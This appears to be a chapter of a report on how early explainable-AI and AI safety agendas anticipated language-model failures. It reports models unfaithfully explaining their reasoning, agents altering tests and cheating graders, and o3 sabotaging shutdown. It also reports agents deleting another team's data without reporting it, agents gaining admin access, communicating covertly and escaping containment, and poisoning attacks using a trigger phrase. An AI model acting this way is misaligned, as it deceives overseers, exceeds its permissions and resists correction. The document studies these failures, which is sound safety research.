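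Eleven teams developed explanation methods, which Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* divides into three strategies. Some teams built models with a structure that people could follow. Others modified deep networks to produce explanations along with their answers. The third strategy was to treat the network as a black box, change its inputs, and fit a simpler model to how its outputs changed.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI*, Gunning (2017) set out the programme's planned measures, which included users' ratings, understanding of the system, performance, trust and ability to correct mistakes. A literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), treated people's performance in actual use as the deciding test. DARPA had meant to give the teams common problems but let them work on many different ones instead. This produced evidence from more settings but made the methods almost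 impossible to rank.

About 12,700 people took part in the studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online labour market. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Letting users give a self-driving system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did, which suggests that users may care more about being able to direct a system than about knowing its reasons.

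*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study built on the strategy game StarCraft 2, in which players could hand some of their troops to an AI helper. The helper was good in some situations and bad in others, so players benefited from learning which were which. They understood the helper better and scored higher after seeing explanations of its behaviour, while the researchers found no significant improvement when players had no explanations. But an earlier version had failed because the game was too complicated for anyone to explain the helper's behaviour in about an hour.

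The same team also trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid and avoids enemies. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, so the researchers asked how it would have moved without a particular enemy. Its responses made no sense. When they removed all the enemies, which should have made the game easier, its score collapsed. Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule to explain. Their explanation tool revealed this serious fault, although it had failed to help a user.

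Much of the wider research on explanations uses less demanding tests. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations, regardless of quality or correctness, make users more satisfied. Satisfaction surveys therefore can't establish that an explanation helped anyone decide when to rely on a machine. Results like those from StarCraft are better evidence, but they come from small, controlled tasks.

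### Reading a language model's internal states

Large language models spread soon after the DARPA programme ended, and they were much harder to explain than most of the systems it had studied. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside them by studying activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes on.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found activity representing "Texas" between the question and the answer. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The replacement is stronger evidence than finding the pattern alone, because it shows that the pattern affected the answer.

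A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's intermediate activations are steering it towards. It does this by averaging many Jacobians, which are tables that record how much each number in a later layer would change if a number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their version sorts activations into groups and largely discards the ones that give poor readings. It found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the work preliminary.

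Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole descriptions instead of single words. One language model turns an activation h into a text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone:

h → text → ĥ

Training reduces the difference between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. A text that captures more of the activation should improve the reconstruction. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this. Auditors need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

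The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which a misleading sentence helps to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Haugh and colleagues had foreseen the same problem for machines that report on themselves, though here a separate model does the reporting.

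Two leading teams have also become less ambitious. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on specific safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic had found internal patterns connected with being tested, suppressed them, and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

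A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work, but now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that the model's text does not reveal and on finding its causes. It has investigated incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Cognitive instrumentation therefore scores "partly adopted" for language models. Developers use it for diagnosis, but they can't yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer.

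### Can a model explain itself?

It would be much easier to ask the model, and most users do.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments included a simple case showing that a model can give a plausible but false explanation of how it reached an answer. Researchers asked a model to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done so. It answered correctly and described the method that children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. But its activations showed that one group of computations had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and that the model had combined the two results.

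The reasoning that many newer models write out has similar gaps. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints about the answer to questions and selected cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%, so an inspector who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

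Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve considerably more than its predecessors without writing down its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 2018 warning about self-reports has held up well. Written reasoning is still worth reading because it sometimes reveals a problem, but finding no mention of a problem is only weak evidence that none exists.

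None of this stopped people from using the models. More than a billion people now use AI, and hardly any of them could explain how it reaches its answers. The verdict on opacity for language-model systems is "caused harm without holding back use", although opacity seldom created faults and mainly hid them and made them slower to correct.

Opacity has held back the use of machines that act physically, but mainly in civil aviation, where authorities find learned components hard to approve partly because they are opaque. Driverless taxis also rely on trained networks, yet they carry passengers every day. Investigators can also learn a lot about a failure without a full explanation of it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, they used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified Elaine Herzberg from moment to moment. They could not tell from the records why the software had failed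 to recognise a person with a bicycle, but they could see how it had discarded her earlier movements.

### Drivers who stopped watching

The roadmaps usually discussed trust as something machines would have to earn. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gave equal weight to the danger of too much trust. People who over-trust a machine rely on it beyond its abilities and stop checking it, while those who distrust a reliable machine underestimate it and leave it unused.

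Their examples included two Teslas that hit stationary fire engines at high speed with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Tesla's manual warned that the car might not detect stationary objects and told drivers to stay alert. But a driver who has watched the car steer correctly for months has little reason to expect trouble, and people are bad at staying watchful for long periods with nothing to do. Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the designers' assumptions about drivers were unrealistic.

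Later evidence supports the concern about misplaced trust. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 42% of regular Autopilot users and 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The US road safety regulator examined 956 crashes in an Autopilot investigation that it closed in April 2024, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and controls.

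These figures show that some people trusted Autopilot too much and that some of them died. They can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because they include no comparison with similar drivers who weren't using it. The verdict on over-trust in machines that act physically is "caused harm without holding back use".

### Accepting bad advice

Controlled studies provide clearer evidence about how people respond to AI advice, because researchers can decide when the advice will be wrong. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

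In another 2023 experiment, management consultants worked on a business problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

An explanation might be expected to help people spot bad advice, but it can also make the advice more persuasive. Let a be the share of cases where the advice is right. Let c and w be the shares of right and wrong advice that the user accepts, and h the user's accuracy after rejecting advice:

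accuracy = a × [c + (1 − c) × h] + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × h

Suppose the machine's advice is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and users who reject it are right 80% of the time (h = 0.8). A user who accepts 80% of the right advice (c) and 50% of the wrong advice (w) will be correct 90.4% of the time. If a persuasive explanation raises c to 95% and w to 90%, accuracy falls slightly to 89.9%, but the user now accepts a machine's mistake in 9% of all cases instead of 5%. An explanation that raised c to 95% but cut w to 30% would lift accuracy to 94.7%. Explanations help most when they make users more selective, and a satisfaction survey would probably not show whether users had become more selective.

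In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's decisions would keep 457 American clinicians from being misled by bad advice. Without AI, the clinicians correctly diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding pictures that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the model's decision recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that chance could explain.

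People make the same mistake outside experiments. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They could have checked the cases in a legal database without knowing anything about the model's internal states. The verdict on over-trust in language-model systems is also "caused harm without holding back use".

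### Did distrust keep people away?

Many people use AI even though they say they distrust it. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In an American Automobile Association survey the same year, 61% of US drivers said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Waymo's service still grew quickly, but a taxi company can grow for years by serving only people who are not afraid.

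The verdict on distrust as an obstacle to widespread use is therefore "has not arisen" for consumer language models and driverless taxis. The 2016 study group forecast that systems would go largely unused without trust. That forecast was wrong for these products, unless trust just means willingness to use them, which would make it true almost by definition.

Excess trust has caused more visible harm than distrust, but the comparison is biased. A crash caused by relying too much on Autopilot may lead to a police report, but when a driver crashes after refusing to switch on a system that would have prevented it, there is no record that distrust contributed. The evidence shows only that excess trust has been at least as important as distrust in the documented cases.

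### The opposing case from medicine and defence

In an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Gunning accepted that a black box might be fine for many commercial applications. But he thought some government, military and medical users would need to know how the AI had reached its answer.

Medicine provides the best evidence that people underuse good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have given its suggestions too little weight, or they may have prompted it less effectively than the researchers did, which would be a problem of skill rather than trust. Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists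 gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

Opacity has not kept AI out of medicine, however. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. A regulator can measure how often an AI system reads scans correctly without knowing how it works. This is harder in aviation, where the failures that matter are so rare that the authorities depend much more on evidence about a system's design. Opacity therefore seems to limit approval mainly where results alone can't provide enough evidence. Slow adoption by hospitals isn't necessarily a sign of distrust either, since cost, liability or old computer systems may also be causes.

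There is much less public evidence from defence. A study from National Intelligence University (2023) tested how people worked with AI agents that recommended settings for a user interface. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were easier to explain, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Explanations may improve experts' work without making them willing to rely on the AI. The study doesn't show that distrust kept any weapon or vehicle out of service.

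The armed forces also have old reasons for caution. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Officers who know that history may hesitate to rely on a new machine even if its software is explained to them.

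## How well did the AI safety agendas of 2015 to 2018 anticipate language models?

Most problems in the engineering roadmaps are about predicting how well a machine will pursue its goal, on the assumption that the goal is right. Some AI researchers worried about the goal itself, because a capable machine could cause harm by doing exactly what its designers had told it to do. Between 2014 and 2018 they published several agendas on the subject. Nearly all the examples were robots, because language models were still of little practical use.

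### Three agendas

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The paper discusses jobs, law and ethics, and divides the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. "Validity" is what engineers call validation. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating a system, and control means people can still correct it once it is running.

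Russell and colleagues used the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to show how a verified machine can still misbehave. If it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own bin, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Under long-term priorities, the researchers predicted that very capable agents would try to manipulate or take over their own reward signals. They also wanted research on "containers" for AI that might misbehave, and on corrigible systems, which don't resist correction or shutdown.

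The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, had published a more theoretical agenda a month earlier. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out work in six areas:

- realistic world-models: how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself
- decision theory: how it should choose when others can predict its choice
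- logical uncertainty: how confident it should be about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out
- Vingean reflection: how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself
- corrigibility
- value learning: how it could learn what people want

MIRI thought that smarter-than-human machines might be decades away and that little was known about their design, so it concentrated on theory that might apply to any design. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, to run in parallel with the first, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The second agenda's eight problems included measuring a system's impact on its surroundings and helping people judge work by a system that knows more than they do.

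*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and deliberately avoided superintelligence. It covered accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. It illustrated each of its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What goes wrong |
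|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective leaves out other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess, or switch off its own vision, so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | People can't afford to check the real objective often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning means trying things |
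| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | The place of use differs from the place of training |

Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make such accidents more likely: reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. They thought systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, usually had limited potential for harm. The first LLMs seemed to belong to this safer group because they learned from text and only produced text. Around 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to solve problems and carry out tasks on computers. All three trends then applied to language models, and the 2016 list became much more relevant than it had been in 2020.

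### Side effects

It may seem easy to stop the robot from breaking vases by charging it for every change:

score = task reward − β × d(sₜ, s₀)

Here d measures how far the current state of the office, sₜ, is from its original state, s₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. But the robot would also be penalised for changes that people made, so it would have a reason to stop them from moving chairs. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is holding a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing would drop it. They also considered penalising influence, measured as the amount of information that an agent's choices can transmit to the world. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit, and a robot might smash a vase to reduce its influence by removing its option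 to smash it later.

Language models can cause accidental damage that a chatbot cannot once they act as agents with access to files. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software components that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and did not report it. A similar accident happened outside a test in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes.

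Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions, and only 6% as reward hacking. About 3% of the reports described severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The collection probably understates reward hacking, since users notice a missing file more easily than a faked test result.

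For language-model systems, the problem's rating is "caused harm without holding back use" and the remedies' rating is "not adopted". Developers mostly rely on user approval for risky commands, restricted environments and backups, none of which requires a definition of "change to the environment". For machines that act physically, the problem arose in another form. Driverless taxis in San Francisco sometimes stopped when their software could not determine how to proceed, and blocked fire engines. Stopping protected people near the car but did not account for people waiting for the fire engine. However, the cars stopped because of a cautious rule, not because they were maximising a reward.

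### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

When a coding agent exploits a loophole, the loophole is usually in the automatic tests that check its program. It may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or it may alter the tests.

Training can encourage cheating when tests can't distinguish it from honest work. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts and passes by cheating in 1%. Cheats then make up 9% of the attempts that training rewards. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds honestly in only 0.1% of attempts but still passes by cheating in 1%, they make up 91%. This fits evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, that some models that don't cheat on standard tasks start cheating again on harder versions.

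The best public comparison of models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal says the scenarios come from 11 environments and each model attempts every variant five times.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
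| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan also uses a broader definition than Amodei and colleagues did, since it counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating. The deleted file described above comes from this test, and Amodei and colleagues would have called it a side effect in 2016.

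Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that has held up. Rogero traces a path from a simulated racing boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing, to agents that break into other computers. But more capable models don't always cheat more often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop adds that the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated. The differences between models seem to come from training, which developers can change.

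Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 test by METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. It cheated just as often when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and in 95% of attempts when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended.

One possible reason for reward hacking is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two by further training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing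 the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
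| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore followed the grader over the company's leaders in both conditions. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released product. The upward trend was also stronger on some coding tests than on others, and some models recognised this kind of experiment as a test. Even so, the result is close to what Russell and colleagues predicted in 2015, which they classed as a long-term problem. The verdict on reward hacking for language-model systems is "caused harm without holding back use". For machines that act physically, it is "has not arisen", because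 there is no good public evidence that a vehicle in ordinary service exploited a loophole in its reward.

### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot can't ask about every object it finds, so it must learn from occasional answers. Developers of language models have the same difficulty with advice, research and long programs, because judging these well takes an expert and a lot of time.

The 2018 agenda by Leike and colleagues anticipated chatbot training better than any other roadmap in the table. They proposed a method in which people compare examples of an agent's work, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to produce work that the reward model rates highly. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to make its language models follow instructions, and it became standard. Leike and colleagues also foresaw that people would eventually be unable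 to judge the work themselves, and suggested that AI assistants help them judge it.

Judgements that are easy to collect can mislead, as they did in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks show whether users liked an answer, but they are weak evidence of whether the answer was good for them.

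AI assistants help with some of this. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair programs. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, though all of them had passed the programs' own tests. But an auditor may do worse when it faces a much stronger model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, studied this by having weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, and estimated that at a gap of 400 points oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in the deception game Mafia, 10% in finding a hidden flaw in code and 9% in a war game. Games are a simplified test, but these rates are far too low for an overseer to be the only safeguard.

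The verdict is "caused harm without holding back use" for language-model systems and "arose in another form" for machines that act physically. Driverless taxi companies can easily see whether a trip went well, but fatal crashes are too rare for them to observe often enough.

### Why safe exploration came late

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes damage things, and even rare damage adds up over many experiments. Amodei and colleagues expected this problem to matter more as reinforcement learning spread.

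For several years, the danger that a system would cause harm while learning by trial and error hardly mattered for language models. A model that learns from text makes its mistakes by guessing the wrong next token, which harms nobody, and it can learn that water and electricity don't mix by reading about it. When developers later added reinforcement learning from human judgements, the model still experimented only by writing replies, which a paid worker or another network scored. Robot developers also avoided much of the danger by training in simulators.

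Coding agents revived the problem because they experiment by running commands on real computers. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months during training in 2026. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

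Shortly afterwards, agents taking a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

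These agents were deliberately looking for a way past a barrier, unlike the robot with the wet mop, which doesn't know about the danger. The episode therefore combines unsafe exploration with reward hacking, and it supports Russell and colleagues' early interest in containers. The verdict for language-model systems is "caused harm without holding back use", with the harm coming about ten years after the warning. For physical machines, it is "arose in another form", because the learning moved into simulators but companies still tested unfinished cars on public roads.

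### Distributional shift

LLMs handle ordinary changes of subject unusually well because their training text covers both offices and factories. But good behaviour they learn in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. In November 2025 Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model also became deceptive and tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

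Language model agents seem to pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's approved cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied even cheats labelled "rejected". The cleaning robot example of 2016 involved one robot working alone, and did not address whether a robot might learn to hide messes by watching another.

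For language models, the verdict on distributional shift is again "caused harm without holding back use". In August 2025, when the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Distributional shift did hold back the use of machines that act in the physical world. Waymo had to prepare for each new city separately, and its cars still drove into construction sites.

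All five problems on the 2016 list arose in language-model systems, a precision of 100%. The list deserves somewhat less credit than that, partly because Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already worked a good deal on exploration and distributional shift, which made those two fairly safe choices and the other three bolder. Several of the people involved also went on to build the systems that their list describes. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, and Christiano and Schulman worked on training from human feedback at OpenAI. Researchers who learned the subject from this list look for these problems and use its names for what they find, which makes other kinds of failure easier to miss.

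### What became of MIRI's agendas

According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled its short-lived 2016 agenda on machine learning when two of its researchers, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left. This was unfortunate in hindsight, since several of the agenda's problems, including impact measures and oversight of systems that know more than their overseers, are close to what developers now struggle with.

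MIRI pursued the older agenda for longer. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made real progress on logical uncertainty with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time, but the algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical. In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions and said it would keep most of the results private. Two years later it reported that its leaders no longer had enough hope in those directions to keep most of its resources on them. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent-foundations researchers left that year.

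MIRI set its problems aside because progress was slow and capabilities were arriving sooner than it had expected, not because anyone had solved the problems or shown that they were unimportant. The assumption that the design of advanced AI was unknown made sense in 2014, but it led to work that was hard to apply once the design turned out to be a large trained network.

The agenda named some of the right problems, but its methods have had little visible effect on how companies build language models. People can now measure corrigibility. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. MIRI's work on world-models concerned agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a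 model that reasons about its own grader is such an agent. Nobody has yet shown that MIRI's theory would have prevented either behavior.

### Were organisations missing from the list?

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures, all from before chatbots became widespread. They concluded that the list focused on what a designer controls and left out the organisations that build and use AI.

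The examples for safe exploration were the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. In both cases, people didn't properly use an existing safety feature. Uber's managers could review recordings of their test drivers but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot but relied on it too heavily to react.

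Their example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Netflix released customers' records for the contest, and some customers sued over their privacy. The harm came from Netflix's decision to release the data rather than from anything the finished software did. For scalable oversight, they used IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. A trial of a new drug in 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, changed how that cancer was treated, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same.

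Raji and Dobbe's argument is strongest for Uber, where the investigators' findings support it. Watson is a weaker example of an oversight problem, because doctors noticed its limits and never used it on patients. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how often organisations are the main cause.

Amodei and colleagues could reply that they openly limited their subject to accidents in machine learning, and that they wrote of their strong support for work on privacy, fairness and policy. Later researchers widened the subject. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), added monitoring and effects on whole systems. A more substantial reply is that organisational safeguards are needed because the technical faults exist. Uber's driver, for example, had to watch the road because the software could not recognise a woman with a bicycle.

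The events at OpenAI in 2026 support both sides. The company missed or underestimated months of warning signs and kept training after finding the intrusion, which is the kind of failure Raji and Dobbe described. But the agents found a new channel within days of the repair, so better management alone would not have been enough. An incident report that used only the five problems of 2016 would have no category for the decision to continue training.

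### Who first saw the danger of the wrong goal?

The agendas and the engineering roadmaps differ greatly in how much they emphasize the possibility that people would give a machine the wrong goal.

| Date | Document | Place given to the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Defense Science Board | Not among the six areas that needed work |
| 2014 | National Research Council | No barrier of its own |
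| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | One of three main challenges |
| January 2015 | Russell and colleagues | One of four technical areas |
| 2016 | Rozier | Arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Two of five problems |
| 2018 | Haugh and colleagues | Not among the ten challenges |
| 2025 | Pentagon guidebook | "Requirements" is one of thirteen challenges |

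The headings exaggerate the difference. Engineers had long distinguished validation from verification because of the danger that a requirement might be wrong. Rozier also came to the subject from formal methods rather than from the dangers of advanced AI.

The AI agendas added the idea that a machine may search for the gap between what people asked for and what they wanted. A drone with a broken detector satisfies a rule about detected aircraft by accident, and it won't get better at doing so. A vacuum cleaner that learns from reward will find the trick with the dirt container because the trick earns reward, and a more capable learner will find subtler tricks. The military and aviation roadmaps mostly dealt with hand-programmed vehicles, which don't search for loopholes. Leaving the idea out was reasonable for those vehicles but would have been a serious mistake for the language-model agents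 of 2026.

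## What did the roadmaps see only in part, or not at all?

A machine with the right goal can still go wrong because it learned from bad examples or because someone deliberately fooled it. The engineering roadmaps partly anticipated both problems. Other problems that matter a great deal for today's language models came up only in passing, in a different sense, or not at all.

### Bugs in the training data

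In September 2018 Haugh and colleagues wrote, "If the intelligence is in the data, then so too are the bugs." A network trained on flawed examples repeats their flaws. One image program meant to tell American military equipment from Russian had instead learned to tell brightly lit pictures from darker ones. Haugh and colleagues wanted testers to check that training data were representative and correctly labelled, much as testers already checked simulators.

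The checkable claim for vehicles was that faulty training data would delay an approval or contribute to an accident by 2025. The public evidence is too thin to support it. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a jointed bus in San Francisco because its software wrongly predicted how the bus would move. Too few jointed buses in the training data could explain the error, but so could a badly designed prediction program. The verdict for machines that act physically is "has not arisen", but it is weak because companies rarely publish their training data.

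For language-model systems, the verdict is "caused harm without holding back use". In April 2025, users' thumbs-up clicks helped make ChatGPT flatter them. The clicks were genuine and correctly recorded, so a search for wrong labels would have found nothing. Haugh and colleagues had also listed "proprietary rights to training data" among the unresolved questions. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

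### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Training a model on bad examples of one task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines as broad misbehaviour that follows from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. One proposed explanation is that models learn a generally bad character more easily than a bad habit confined to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause still "contested".

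An attacker can also plant bad examples deliberately, which is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

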